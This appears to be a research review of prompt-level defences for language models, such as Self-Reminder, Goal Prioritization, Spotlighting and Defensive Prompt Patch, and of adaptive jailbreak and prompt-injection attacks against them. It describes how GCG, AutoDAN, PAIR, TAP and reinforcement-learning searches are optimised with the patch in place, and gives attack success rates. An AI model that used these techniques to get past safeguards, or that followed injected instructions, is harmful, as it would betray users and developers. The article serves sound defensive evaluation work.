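# Do prompt-level defences for language models hold when the attacker optimises against them?

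## What is a defence patch, and what makes an attack on it adaptive?

A prompt-level defence protects a large language model by changing only the model's input. Developers add a defence patch, a fixed piece of text before or after the user's input that instructs the model to refuse harmful requests or to ignore instructions planted in a document. Some versions adjust embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent text inside the model, instead of words. A patch needs no retraining, and it works even on a rented model whose weights the developer can't access. In published tests, patches have often cut the success rate of known attacks to a few per cent. But most of those tests used attacks prepared without the patch, and it is far from clear that success rates would stay this low if attackers could prepare new attacks against it.

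### Refusals and the ways round them

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. The probability of a whole response r, made of tokens r₁ to rₖ, after an input x is therefore a product:

P(r | x) = P(r₁ | x) × P(r₂ | x, r₁) × … × P(rₖ | x, r₁, …, rₖ₋₁)

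Every factor depends on the entire input x, so changing a few tokens anywhere in it can change all the probabilities. This is why both patches and attacks can work.

Language models are trained in stages, which NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Pre-training on internet text teaches the model to predict the next token, whatever the text is about. Developers then fine-tune the model on example answers and use reinforcement learning from human feedback to reward the kinds of response people prefer. Refusal training is the part of this later training that makes the model likely to refuse harmful requests. It makes harmful responses less probable in contexts like those the training covered, but the model can still produce them.

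A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse. In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks Through Goal Prioritization*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) hypothesise that jailbreaks work because models are trained to be both helpful and safe but are never explicitly taught which goal takes priority when the two conflict. A model then refuses a harmful question asked directly but answers it when it appears in a role-play or an unusual format.

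In prompt injection, by contrast, the user is the victim. The attacker hides instructions in data that the model processes for that user, such as a web page or an email. The wording may be harmless. A request to transfer fifty dollars is an attack if it comes from a stranger's email rather than from the account holder. NIST traces the problem to instructions and data reaching the model through the same channel, and compares it with SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into a web form. Early telephone networks had a similar flaw. Control tones travelled on the same line as voices, so callers who could imitate the tones made free calls.

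### Patches written by hand, and patches found by search

Self-Reminder is an early patch that many later papers use for comparison. Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders*, put a short instruction before the user's query and another after it. Both tell ChatGPT that it should be responsible and "should not generate harmful or misleading content". A user who asks for a summary of a film review still gets one. Reminders on both sides of the query worked better than a reminder on one side. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), a study of jailbreak detection, still uses Self-Reminder as a baseline and keeps the name ChatGPT in the wording, although it tests a different kind of model.

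Zhang and colleagues objected that a reminder stresses safety without ranking it against helpfulness. Their patch, Goal Prioritization, tells the model to put safety above helpfulness and then shows it two worked examples. In the version reprinted in *Defensive Prompt Patch* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a question about getting good grades receives a full answer and a question about attacking a computer network receives a refusal. Each answer opens with reasoning about whether the request is safe, and the developer can hide this reasoning from the user. On ChatGPT, attacks succeeded about three times as often when the researchers removed either the examples or the reasoning.

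Against prompt injection, a patch has to help the model tell data from instructions. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, describe three ways to do it:

- Delimiting puts a special symbol before and after the untrusted document, and tells the model to obey nothing between the symbols.
- Datamarking spreads a symbol through the whole document, so that a line from a novel becomes "In^this^manner^Cosette^traversed^the^labyrinth".
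- Encoding converts the document into a format such as base64, which a capable model can read but which looks nothing like the developer's instructions.

Hines and colleagues say they do not clearly understand why this helps. Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that its version of datamarking worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the injected phrases. If so, the marks may help more by garbling the particular phrases attackers used than by helping the model identify where a text came from.

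Prompt sandwiching is a simpler defence that repeats the task after the untrusted text. In *Sandwich Defense*, Schulhoff gives the example of a translation prompt that follows the user's text with "Remember, you are translating the above text to French." Companies recommend such measures to their customers. For example, Salesforce's *Use Random Sequence Enclosures and Prompt Sandwiching* advises developers to repeat their instructions and enclose untrusted data in random markers.

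A computer can also search for the patch. Xie and colleagues had GPT-4 revise their reminders over several rounds. Xiong and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which rewrites and recombines candidate sentences and keeps those that score best on refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. RPO (Robust Prompt Optimization) uses gradients instead and produces a suffix that people can hardly read. For Llama-2, the sentence the genetic algorithm selected was "Kindly furnish a thorough response to the former user's question." It doesn't mention safety, which raises the question of how such a patch stops attacks.

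### Who controls which part of the input

Write u for the request, a for the attacker's text and d for the patch. With ⊕ for joining sequences end to end, the protected input is

x = u ⊕ a ⊕ d

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user and writes both u and a. In a prompt injection, an innocent user writes u, and the attacker controls only a, the passage planted in the email or web page. In both cases the defender controls d and decides where it goes. Self-Reminder and Prompt Sandwiching place text on both sides of the input, Goal Prioritization places it before the request, and datamarking also rewrites a before it reaches the model. The formula shows the simplest case, with the patch at the end.

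The attacker cannot delete d, but the model computes its probabilities from the joined sequence, and no fixed rule gives d more weight than a. Any authority the patch has comes from the model's training to follow instructions, which an attacker can also exploit. Early results are consistent with this. Goal Prioritization cut attack success only from 57.8% to 35.0% on the small open model Vicuna-7B, but from 68.2% to 19.2% on the larger Vicuna-33B. Zhang and colleagues conclude that stronger models follow both attack and defence instructions more faithfully.

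### Reading a success rate

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test cases in which the attack obtains the forbidden behaviour. A judge, which can be a person or a program, decides which cases count as successes. Hines and colleagues used harmless injections that asked the model to return a single keyword, and counted a success only when the reply was exactly that keyword. A summary that only mentioned the planted instruction did not count. Some jailbreak studies search the reply for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and treat their absence as a success. This method is simple, but it misclassifies a reply that apologises and then complies. Zhang and colleagues used a trained classifier with an accuracy of about 96%. They report an ASR of 3.6% for ChatGPT under Goal Prioritization, which is about as large as the classifier's error rate of 4%.

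An ASR should also be compared with an undefended baseline, the success rate of the same attack on the same model without the patch. Self-Reminder cut the ASR from 67.21% to 19.34% on ChatGPT and from 20.00% to 4.65% on GPT-4. It removed between 70% and 80% of the successes on both models, although the defended ASRs alone make it look four times as good on GPT-4. GPT-4's lower figure came mostly from its own training. In the *AutoDojo* benchmark (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), the standard injection succeeded against an undefended Claude-Haiku-4.5 only 0.3% of the time, so even a defence that did nothing would score close to zero on that model.

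A defence can also score well by refusing everything, so evaluators measure utility, meaning how well the defended model still answers harmless requests. Ma and colleagues count how often an agent, a model that acts through software tools, completes the user's task when there is no injection. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 compare each model's answers with those of an older model. Under their patch, ChatGPT's win rate on one set of everyday questions fell from 96.3% to 87.5%, and Vicuna-7B's fell from 72.5% to 50.0%. Self-Reminder reduced utility less. ChatGPT's scores on most standard language tasks barely changed, though its score on one test of logical inference dropped by almost four points.

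### Three tests

An evaluator can obtain the attacker's text in three ways, and the resulting rates mean different things.

A fixed-list test reuses old attacks. Xie and colleagues took 76 jailbreak prompts from a public website, set aside two that needed manual work, and kept the 58 that succeeded against the undefended ChatGPT more than 20% of the time, which they combined with ten harmful instructions to make 580 cases. The people who wrote those jailbreaks did not have to contend with the patch. Zhang and colleagues paired 50 jailbreak prompts with 20 questions. Hines and colleagues generated 1,000 documents containing variations on one simple injection, and datamarking cut GPT-3.5-Turbo's attack success rate on them from about 50% to about 3%. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that most defence evaluations still use a fixed list of known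 injections.

A transfer test does use a search, but runs it on the unprotected model. The search looks for

the a that maximises P(r | u ⊕ a)

where r is a response that complies. The evaluator then adds the patch and tries the finished text on u ⊕ a ⊕ d. Fixed-list and transfer tests are both non-adaptive.

In an adaptive test the attacker designs or optimises the text against the defended model itself. In the same notation, the search looks for

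the a that maximises P(r | u ⊕ a ⊕ d)

The two objectives differ only in d, but that makes a large difference. A transfer test measures whether the best text for one problem happens to solve another. An optimised string may depend on fine details of the probabilities, and a patch shifts all of them, so the string can fail even though a slightly different one would succeed. Perhaps any added sentence would have made it fail. The wording of the polite request for a "thorough response" that the genetic search found for Llama-2 suggests that it may work this way, but is not enough to establish it.

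Delimiting can pass a test on a fixed list of attacks without being robust, because those attacks were not written with delimiters in mind. An attacker who writes for an unprotected summariser has no reason to consider boundary symbols, so the injected text stays inside them and often fails. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, delimiters halved the attack success rate. An attacker who learns of the scheme can include the closing symbol and make the rest of the text look like the developer's own words. Hines and colleagues point this out themselves and advise against delimiting in practice. For datamarking, they suggest a random marker for each request. If the marker consists of k characters drawn from a set of N, a single guess succeeds with probability 1/Nᵏ. This stops an attacker from forging the marker, but the attacker can still search for phrasings that work despite the marks.

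Self-Reminder's 19.34% attack success rate is a mean over 58 prompts, some of which Xie and colleagues found much harder to defend against than others. The mean understates the risk from a real attacker, who would try them all and keep the ones that get through instead of picking one at random. This is already a crude adaptive attack, and it requires no new text.

The early papers included attacks tailored to their patches. Xie and colleagues wrote two attacks that told ChatGPT to ignore the instructions around the query, and judged the reminder generally robust to them. Zhang and colleagues wrote four that tried to reverse the ranking of goals, and the attack success rate on ChatGPT rose from 3.6% to 7.8%. These attacks were adaptive in design, but a few hand-written prompts cover very little of what a persistent attacker might try.

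Researchers disagree about how hard the attacker must try. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that attackers should change their strategy to counter the particular defence and use considerable resources to do so. They do not accept an off-the-shelf optimiser with a small search budget (the number of queries, optimisation steps or hours of computing that the attacker may use). A low adaptive ASR shows only that one search failed, since an adaptive search can do worse than an old attack. Ma and colleagues saw this in a few cases, mostly against defences that were already weak, because they required their search to return a text different from every one it started from.

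Searches also differ in how much access the attacker has to the model. White-box attackers can read the model's weights and compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input would alter the output. GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), a method from 2023, uses these gradients to choose token replacements in an attack string. Black-box attackers can only send inputs and see outputs. Nasr and colleagues separate those who also receive the model's probabilities from those who see only the generated text. A black-box attacker can still be adaptive. In Ma and colleagues' set-up, the attacker does not know which defence is running, or whether there is one, and learns only how often an injection worked. The search adjusts to the defence because the defence is active during every trial.

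For a given model, patch, judge and search budget, there are three attack success rates to compare: the baseline rate without the patch, the rate for attacks prepared without the patch (non-adaptive), and the rate for attacks optimised with the patch in place (adaptive). For a patch that leaves the model acceptably useful, the question is how far the adaptive rate rises above the non-adaptive rate and whether it returns to the baseline. If the adaptive rate stays low, the strength of the search also matters.

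## How does an attacker optimise with the patch in place?

An attacker can optimise against a patch by running an ordinary attack search with the patch added to every input it tries. The search needs almost no other change, but it may produce a very different attack text than it would without the patch.

### The loss with and without the patch

Most automated searches minimise a loss, a number that falls as an attack gets closer to working. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) sets out the usual one, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model begins its reply with a fixed compliant phrase, such as "Sure, here is how to". Call this phrase r, and as before write u for the request, a for the attacker's text and d for the patch. An attacker who prepares a text on the unprotected model minimises

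L₀(a) = −log P(r | u ⊕ a)

An adaptive attacker minimises

L₁(a) = −log P(r | u ⊕ a ⊕ d)

The logarithm turns the product of token probabilities into a sum, and a lower loss always means a more probable r.

When an attacker optimises "jointly" with a patch, only a changes. In the version of GCG that Xiong and colleagues ran against their patches, the program cannot edit the patch's positions. In each round, it swaps tokens in a, keeps d unchanged at the end, and computes the loss on the whole protected input. An attacker who could edit d could simply delete it and bring back the unprotected model. After the search, the attacker submits only u ⊕ a, and the developer's software adds d as it does for every user. If part of the patch is random, such as a new marker for each request, the attacker can minimise the average loss over many draws.

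Some other defences force the attacker to change the loss. A detector, for example, is a separate program that flags suspicious inputs, and its verdict does not appear in the model's probabilities. *Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* therefore adds a penalty for being flagged, with a weight λ that sets how much evasion matters relative to compliance. The attacker needs no such term against a patch, because P(r | u ⊕ a ⊕ d) already includes the patch's whole effect on the reply.

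### The best adaptive attack is at least as good as any transferred one

Let A be the set of all texts the attacker could use, up to some maximum length. The model's vocabulary is finite, so A is finite too, and at least one text in it has the lowest loss with the patch in place. Call that text a₁. By definition,

L₁(a₁) ≤ L₁(a) for every a in A

Now take any transferred attack a₀. It may come from a search on the unprotected model or from a public website, but it is still a text in A. Therefore

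L₁(a₁) ≤ L₁(a₀)

and the compliant phrase is at least as probable after a₁ as after a₀. The two losses are equal only if a₀ happens to be a best text against the patched model as well.

This proof uses no facts about language models and would work for any defence. It doesn't establish the size of the gap or cover the undefended baseline. A very good patch could raise the loss of every text in A so far that even a₁ is useless.

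Suppose A contains just three texts. A loss L corresponds to a probability of e^(−L), which gives:

| Text | Loss without patch | Probability without patch | Loss with patch | Probability with patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | 67% | 2.3 | 10% |
| Second | 0.9 | 41% | 0.8 | 45% |
| Third | 1.1 | 33% | 1.9 | 15% |

A search on the unprotected model picks the first text. Adding the patch cuts the probability that this text produces the compliant phrase from 67% to 10%. A search with the patch in place picks the second text, which produces the phrase with probability 45%. Against this attacker, the patch removes only a third of the risk, not the 85% an evaluator would infer from testing the first text alone. The difference between the two texts grows if the attacker can ask for several independent replies. In five tries, the first text produces the phrase at least once with probability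 41%, and the second with probability 95%.

A fixed-list test that averaged over the three texts would suggest that the patch roughly halves the risk, because the mean probability falls from 47% to 23%.

It helps to write the patch's effect on a given text as

Δ(a) = L₁(a) − L₀(a)

In the example, Δ is 1.9 for the first text, −0.1 for the second and 0.8 for the third. If Δ were the same for every text, both searches would pick the same one, and a transfer test would measure the patch accurately. But Δ varies, and a transfer test measures it only at the one text the search chose for its low L₀. The adaptive attacker minimises L₀(a) + Δ(a), so they can choose a text that is mediocre against the unprotected model if the patch barely affects it. The example uses toy numbers, so how much Δ varies in real models has to be measured.

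### Four families of search

An attacker can't check every text in A, since a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens gives about 6 × 10⁴⁴ sequences of just ten tokens. Nasr and colleagues describe practical searches as variations on one loop, in which the attacker proposes candidate texts, scores them on the defended system, selects the promising ones and updates how it proposes more. These searches differ mainly in how they propose candidates and what feedback they need.

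**Gradient-guided token replacement** needs the most access. GCG computes how the loss would change if each attacker token's embedding moved slightly. An attacker can only swap whole tokens, so the gradient is a rough guide, and GCG uses it only to shortlist replacements. It then tries a batch of swaps on the full input, keeps the one with the lowest loss and repeats. The attacker needs the model's weights and the exact patch, because GCG cannot compute L₁ or its gradient without d in the input. The search is also slow: GCG as first published makes about a quarter of a million queries to tune one short suffix, by Nasr and colleagues' figures. They call current gradient attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend methods that work on text directly.

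**Genetic and tree searches** keep a pool of candidates and vary the best ones. AutoDAN, a genetic method from 2023, starts from readable jailbreak templates, then replaces words with synonyms and swaps sentences between templates. It ranks the candidates by the loss, so it needs the model's probabilities but no gradients. Xiong and colleagues based the search for their defence patch on AutoDAN, so the attacker and defender in that study used much the same algorithm with opposite targets.

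PAIR and TAP, also from 2023, need even less. In PAIR, a second language model writes a prompt, reads the target's reply and a judge's score, and revises the prompt. TAP writes several revisions of each prompt, discards the off-topic ones before sending them to the target, and keeps the highest-scoring of the rest. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) uses an attacker of this type. It notes that the resulting prompts look like ordinary conversation rather than garbled tokens, and that an attacker who reads each response can learn where a defence works and where it fails.

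The attacker's search depends heavily on the quality of the feedback. If the attacker learns only whether an attempt succeeded, it can't tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt, and Nasr and colleagues say the search then becomes essentially random. They used a critic model to rate each attempt from 1 to 10, and passed the rating and the target's output to the model that wrote the next candidates. They think the choice of evolutionary algorithm makes little difference.

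**Reinforcement learning** trains the model that writes the attacks. The model proposes an attack, sees the defended system's output and a numerical score, and tries again for a few rounds. Training then adjusts its weights so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. This needs many attempts and a score that is higher for failed attempts that came closer to working. Against RPO, Nasr and colleagues combined a harm classifier's score with a measure of how probable the target text was, so this attack needed probabilities as well as text. They also gave the attacking model the method section of the paper that described each defence. The score rose smoothly against some defences, but against a detector built around a hidden key, the attacker did badly at first, then found a few texts that partly worked and quickly refined them, a jump that an evaluator who stopped early would have missed.

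**People** can work with the least feedback. In Nasr and colleagues' competition, more than 500 participants typed injections into a web page, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and learned whether the attack had succeeded. Shorter attacks scored higher, so participants had a reason to keep refining attacks that already worked. People can also form theories about why an attempt failed, which a numerical score does not explain.

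The participants did not know that defences might be running, and they didn't need to. Every reply reflects the patch, so an attacker can compare candidates under L₁ or some substitute for it without reading d. Keeping a patch secret prevents a direct gradient attack on it, but the attacker can still use the other three families. Secrecy may still slow the attacker down, since a description of the defence can suggest where to start.

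Searching by query has a disadvantage for the attacker because the failed attempts happen on the defender's system. David C (2025), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, suggests logging failed tool calls because attackers will probably have to refine an attack before it works. An attacker who has a copy of the model and the patch can refine the attack in private.

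### How an adaptive attack can score lower

The inequality applies to the loss of the best text in A, but a published success rate is based on a judge's verdict on the text a search found. The adaptive rate can therefore be lower than the transferred one, either because the search missed the best text or because the judge's verdict does not always agree with the loss.

The search may simply be weak. GCG always takes the best swap in its current batch, so it can get stuck at a local minimum, a text that no single swap improves even though much better texts exist. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this by sometimes accepting a slightly worse swap. They found that plain GCG got harmful replies from GPT-OSS-20B, an open model with 20 billion parameters, for only 4.0% of one set of harmful requests, compared with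 62.6% for a model with half a billion. They explain the gap by arguing that larger models have more complicated loss surfaces. That is plausible, but they also kept the search small to save computing time, so we can't tell from this result how much a larger search would have found.

A defence can deliberately hinder the attacker's search. *Snare* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model so that suffix searches run into deceptive local minima. This changes the weights, so it is not a prompt-level defence, but a patch could have a similar effect by accident. The search would then fail, but a different search method might still find effective attacks.

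An evaluator can include the transferred attack among the starting candidates and return the text with the lowest L₁ seen at any point in the search. The result then can't have a higher L₁ than the transferred attack, however poor the search. This precaution takes little compute, but it guarantees only the order of the two losses.

The loss is not always a close proxy for harm, because a model can begin with "Sure" and then refuse. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, saw this often enough to treat such replies as a separate class of failure. They also found that many GCG suffixes raised the success rate even when they forced replies to start with agreement, so the suffixes helped the attacker in ways the loss does not measure. Suffixes from the same procedure varied widely in strength. Most worked on at least 2% of the harmful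 instructions tested, and the strongest worked on between 20% and 60%.

Tan and colleagues' results show how much a proxy for harm can differ from harm itself. On the half-billion-parameter model, GCG succeeded 93.3% of the time when the judge only checked for refusal phrases, but 62.6% when GPT-4o decided whether the reply was harmful. On a model with one billion parameters, their modified search raised the success rate under the refusal-phrase check from 68.7% to 73.6%, while the rate of harmful replies stayed about the same.

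Reinforcement learning is prone to the same problem. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, the attacker had to make a model output a target word, which the attacker could choose. The attacker learned to repeat a string many times, because language models tend to continue repetitions. This raised the score but showed nothing about the defence. Nasr and colleagues recommend reading the attacks as well as counting them, and checked their own successes by hand.

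In 2024, Xiong and colleagues reported that adaptive AutoDAN attacks on Llama-2 with RPO succeeded less often than transferred ones, at 17% compared with 28%. This does not contradict the inequality. The adaptive search may have found worse texts, or its lower losses may not have led to replies that the judge counted as successes. Chance could also explain much of the gap, since each rate rests on about 100 requests, and 11 points is a little under two standard errors if the two runs are treated as independent samples. They also report a smaller drop, from 42% to 36%, for an attack that shows the model invented examples of compliance. The inequality doesn't apply to that attack, because its adaptive version adds the patch to each example without searching.

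### Why added text is a weak barrier

The inequality would hold even for a perfect defence. Explaining why patches in particular would fail requires understanding how language models use their input. The evidence on this is a mixture of proofs about simplified models, experiments on small models and informed guesswork.

David C argues that prompt injection lacks the cure that SQL injection has, although many web security specialists assume the two work alike. Database software can prevent SQL injection by passing data through a route that it never executes. A language model has no such route, because internally there is "only ever 'next token'", and labels such as "data" are more text. Marking untrusted passages can make an attack harder, David C says, but may never stop it completely. This shows that a patch cannot enforce a boundary the way database software can, but not how hard any particular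 patch is to overcome.

*On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (2024) compared models' internal representations of queries with and without safety prompts. The prompts did not clearly improve the models' ability to tell harmful queries from harmless ones, but they moved the representations of queries in general in a direction that made refusal more likely. If patches have the same effect, that would explain why a sentence that never mentions safety can work as a patch, and why patches often reduce utility. An attacker might then only need text that moves the representation back far enough, though this is conjecture.

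In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) use control theory, the study of which states of a system an input can bring about, to examine how far text can steer a language model. They took passages from Wikipedia as fixed text and searched for up to ten tokens that, placed in front, would make a chosen token the most likely continuation. An attack followed by a suffix patch has the same order, with controllable tokens before fixed ones. For the 75 tokens that were already most likely, the search succeeded at least 85% of the time on all three models tested. Sometimes four tokens or fewer made one of the least likely tokens the most likely.

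So an output can be reachable even if it has a low probability under the fixed text. But when targets were drawn evenly from the whole vocabulary, the search reached only 46% of them on Falcon-7b, and it is unclear whether the rest were impossible or the search missed them. The experiments also used 2023 models and single-token targets. Getting a model trained to refuse to write a full harmful answer is harder.

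Bhargava and colleagues also prove a limit on control for one layer of self-attention, the part of a model that passes information between tokens. They measure how far the output that the fixed text would produce alone points away from the output the attacker wants. If that distance is greater than kγ, no k attacker tokens can correct it, where γ depends on the layer's weights, the fixed text and the maximum size of the attacker's embeddings. The limit grows in proportion to k, so more attacker tokens leave fewer outputs out of reach, a point that *When control meets large language models* (2026) repeats in its survey. Other things being equal, a longer patch makes the attacker's job harder, because the denominator of γ includes a sum over the fixed tokens. The theorem could therefore favour the defender when the patch is long and the attack is short. But it covers only one layer of a network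 that has dozens, and it does not show that outputs within the limit are reachable.

A second theorem measures the contest in sentences. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, assume that a model's output distribution P is a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here α is the weight of the bad part, which may be tiny but is not zero. Text that is more typical of P₋ than of P₊ works as evidence, and each such sentence moves weight towards the bad part. A protective prefix moves weight the other way. Under further assumptions about how far the two parts differ, Wolf and colleagues prove that some attack text will still bring out the bad behaviour, with a length of at most

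constant + (β′/β) × (length of the prefix) + a term that grows more slowly

where β and β′ are lower and upper bounds on how much one sentence can distinguish the two parts. For one behaviour in Llama 2 13B they estimated the ratio β′/β at 1.5. Each sentence the defender adds then costs the attacker about one and a half more, plus the slower term. A longer patch delays the attack by a limited amount and never rules it out, unless the developer also limits the length of the input.

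The paper tested the prediction by feeding the model more and more sentences in the style of the bad behaviour. The model switched to that behaviour after roughly three sentences, and a standard protective prompt delayed the switch by about one sentence. The behaviour was a personality trait, not compliance with dangerous requests, and a second model had to be fine-tuned to stand in for P₋. The theorem is proved for mixtures, and it remains open whether real models are mixtures of this kind and whether the result still holds when the patch is placed after the attack.

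Ben-Tov and colleagues studied the internal activity of the models, mainly the small Gemma 2 2B. A chat model's input ends with a few formatting tokens just before the reply. When they blocked the flow of information from a GCG suffix to those tokens, attacks that had succeeded almost always failed. When they copied the activity at those tokens from a successful attack into a failed one, most of the failed attacks succeeded. GCG suffixes contributed about 1.5 times as much to the last formatting token as other kinds of suffix, and the contribution of the harmful request itself nearly vanished.

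This is good evidence that optimised text can greatly reduce the influence of other text in the same input, including the request and perhaps a patch. A patch at the end of the input sits between the attacker's text and the formatting tokens, and might have more influence there than at the front. But these experiments did not include a patch, and readable attacks may work differently, since handcrafted jailbreaks in the same comparison dominated the last token far less.

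Nasr and colleagues, who provide the most direct observation of readable attacks, saw no measurable difference between the types of attack that worked on models with prompting defences and the types that worked on models without them. One successful injection against Prompt Sandwiching presented the malicious actions as a check required before the user's request could go ahead. Repeating the user's task does little against an injection presented as a step in that task, and a model more strongly directed towards finishing the task may be more likely to comply.

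## What happened when Defensive Prompt Patch was attacked this way?

Xiong and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to find Defensive Prompt Patch (DPP). They prepared several attacks twice, once against the unprotected model and once with the patch in place. Attacks prepared without the patch succeeded against the patched models about 4% of the time on Llama-2-7B-Chat and 2% on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. When attacks were prepared with the patch in place, the best one succeeded 84% of the time on Mistral. The patch held up much better on Llama-2, where no attack that changed only the text succeeded more than 16% of the time.

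Xiong and colleagues posted the study as a preprint in May 2024 and published it in July 2025 in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They changed the description of the defence in the title from "interpretable" to "generalizable", but both versions test the same two models. The rates below come from the preprint. Both models date from 2023, so the absolute figures are out of date, but the gap between the two tests is still of interest.

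### How the search finds a patch

The search starts from a prototype, a draft of the defensive sentence. GPT-4 rewrites the prototype several times without changing its meaning or length, which gives a pool of candidates. The program then adds each candidate d to a harmful query and to a harmless one, and computes how probable the desired replies are. In the notation used so far, the score is roughly

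S(d) = α log P(refusal | harmful query ⊕ d) + β log P(helpful answer | harmless query ⊕ d)

The weights α and β set the balance between refusing and helping. A patch that made the model refuse everything would do well on the refusal term and badly on the helpfulness term.

In each round the program keeps the best tenth of the pool unchanged. It swaps pieces of sentences between other candidates and occasionally has GPT-4 rewrite one. It also scores individual words by how well the candidates containing them did, so that high-scoring words can spread to other candidates. After up to 100 rounds it moves on to another pair of queries, and at the end it returns the best candidate.

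Xiong and colleagues weighted helpfulness ten times as heavily as refusal for Llama-2, which already refused many harmful requests. They did the opposite for Mistral, which refused far fewer. This may explain why the search selected an odd request for a "thorough response" for Llama-2. With those weights, a sentence that slightly improves ordinary answers can score higher than one that warns against harm. The Mistral patch more bluntly instructs the model to begin with "I'm sorry" if the query concerns "defective components", and "I'm sorry" is one of the phrases the study's keyword judge searches for.

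Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that the method produces a poor patch when it starts from a poor prototype, and that its repeated calls to GPT-4 make the search expensive.

### The same attacks with and without the patch

The harmful requests came from AdvBench, a public list. Most attacks used its first 100 requests, while PAIR and TAP used 50. For the non-adaptive test, Xiong and colleagues prepared every attack against the unprotected model, then added the patch.

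For the adaptive test, the Defensive Prompt Patch paper ran GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and TAP with the patch attached to every prompt the search tried. ICA, the attack built on invented examples of compliance, has no search, so the paper copied the patch into the examples. The model's prompt then contained several examples in which the assistant complied despite the patch.

The tests left out Base64, a fixed attack that encodes the request in another format, and added an attack called Catastrophic. Catastrophic leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the software picks each token. The attacker must control those settings, and the test of this attack used a different list of requests.

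| Model | Attack | No patch | DPP, non-adaptive | DPP, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | GCG | 55% | 4% | 12% |
| Llama-2 | AutoDAN | 64% | 10% | 11% |
| Llama-2 | ICA | 69% | 0% | 16% |
| Llama-2 | PAIR | 10% | 4% | not run |
| Llama-2 | TAP | 12% | 4% | not run |
| Llama-2 | Base64 | 99% | 1% | not run |
| Llama-2 | Catastrophic | not given | not run | 24.7% |
| Mistral | GCG | 99% | 2% | 39% |
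| Mistral | AutoDAN | 97% | 3% | 47% |
| Mistral | ICA | 96% | 1% | 0% |
| Mistral | PAIR | 100% | 4% | 83.7% |
| Mistral | TAP | 100% | 2% | 84% |
| Mistral | Base64 | 99% | 0% | not run |
| Mistral | Catastrophic | not given | not run | 27.7% |

The most striking results are for TAP on Mistral, where the patch removes 98% of the successes when tested with transferred prompts, but only 16% once TAP has access to the patched model's replies. PAIR's figures are nearly the same. (83.7% is not a whole number of successes out of 50, but it is 41 out of 49, so one request probably dropped out.) The settings listed for PAIR allow only about two dozen attempts per request.

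The two "adaptive" attacks are PAIR and TAP used in the ordinary way, since anyone who pointed either at a deployed chatbot would be talking to the patched model from the first message. The 84% is the attack's success rate under those conditions. The 2% and 4% are the rates for an attacker who develops each prompt on an unprotected copy, sends the finished prompt to the real system and doesn't use the reply to revise it.

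The practised prompts probably transferred so badly because PAIR and TAP stop at the first prompt that works. Unprotected Mistral was so easy to jailbreak that both attacks succeeded on all 50 requests, and many of those prompts may have been early, unrefined attempts. They only had to be strong enough to jailbreak the unprotected model. A modest patch could therefore stop nearly all of them, while an attacker who kept searching could still find better ones.

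On Llama-2 the changes are smaller, so sampling noise matters more. With 100 requests per test, the rise from 4% to 12% for GCG is about two standard errors if the two runs are treated as independent samples. The rise from 0% to 16% for ICA is too large to be explained by chance, while the one-point change for AutoDAN is within sampling noise. On Mistral, chance can't explain any of the four large increases.

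### Averages over different attacks

Xiong and colleagues report an average ASR of 3.8% on Llama-2 and 2.0% on Mistral for non-adaptive attacks. The adaptive averages are 15.9% and 46.9%. The two sets of averages cover different attacks, so subtracting one from the other would not give a like-for-like comparison.

For Llama-2, the non-adaptive average covers six attacks (GCG, AutoDAN, ICA, Base64, PAIR and TAP). The adaptive average covers only four. Three of them are GCG, AutoDAN and ICA, and the fourth is Catastrophic, which was not in the non-adaptive test and had the highest success rate of the four. For Mistral, both averages cover six attacks, but the adaptive one includes Catastrophic instead of Base64.

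Averaging over the shared attacks alone gives a fairer comparison:

| Model | Shared attacks | No patch | DPP, non-adaptive | DPP, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | GCG, AutoDAN, ICA | 62.7% | 4.7% | 13.0% |
| Mistral | GCG, AutoDAN, ICA, PAIR, TAP | 98.4% | 2.4% | 50.7% |

The correction makes the patch look better on Llama-2, where the attack success rate rises a little less than threefold instead of fourfold. The patch removes 93% of the successes in the non-adaptive test and 79% in the adaptive one. On Mistral, the correction makes the patch look slightly worse. The share of successes removed there falls from 98% in the non-adaptive test to 48% in the adaptive one.

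Even the corrected Mistral average overstates how well the patch works, because it includes ICA, which never succeeded and involves no search. Over the four attacks that do search, the mean success rate rises from 2.8% to 63.4%. An attacker who knew these results would choose TAP, which succeeded about five times in six.

### Did the hand-written patches do any better?

Xiong and colleagues ran the same tests on Self-Reminder, Goal Prioritization and other rival defences. The "system prompt" is a standard paragraph asking the model to be helpful, honest and safe, and they tested it only on Mistral. The rates below are again means over the shared attacks. The win rate is the share of ordinary questions on which an automatic judge preferred the model's answer to an older OpenAI model's.

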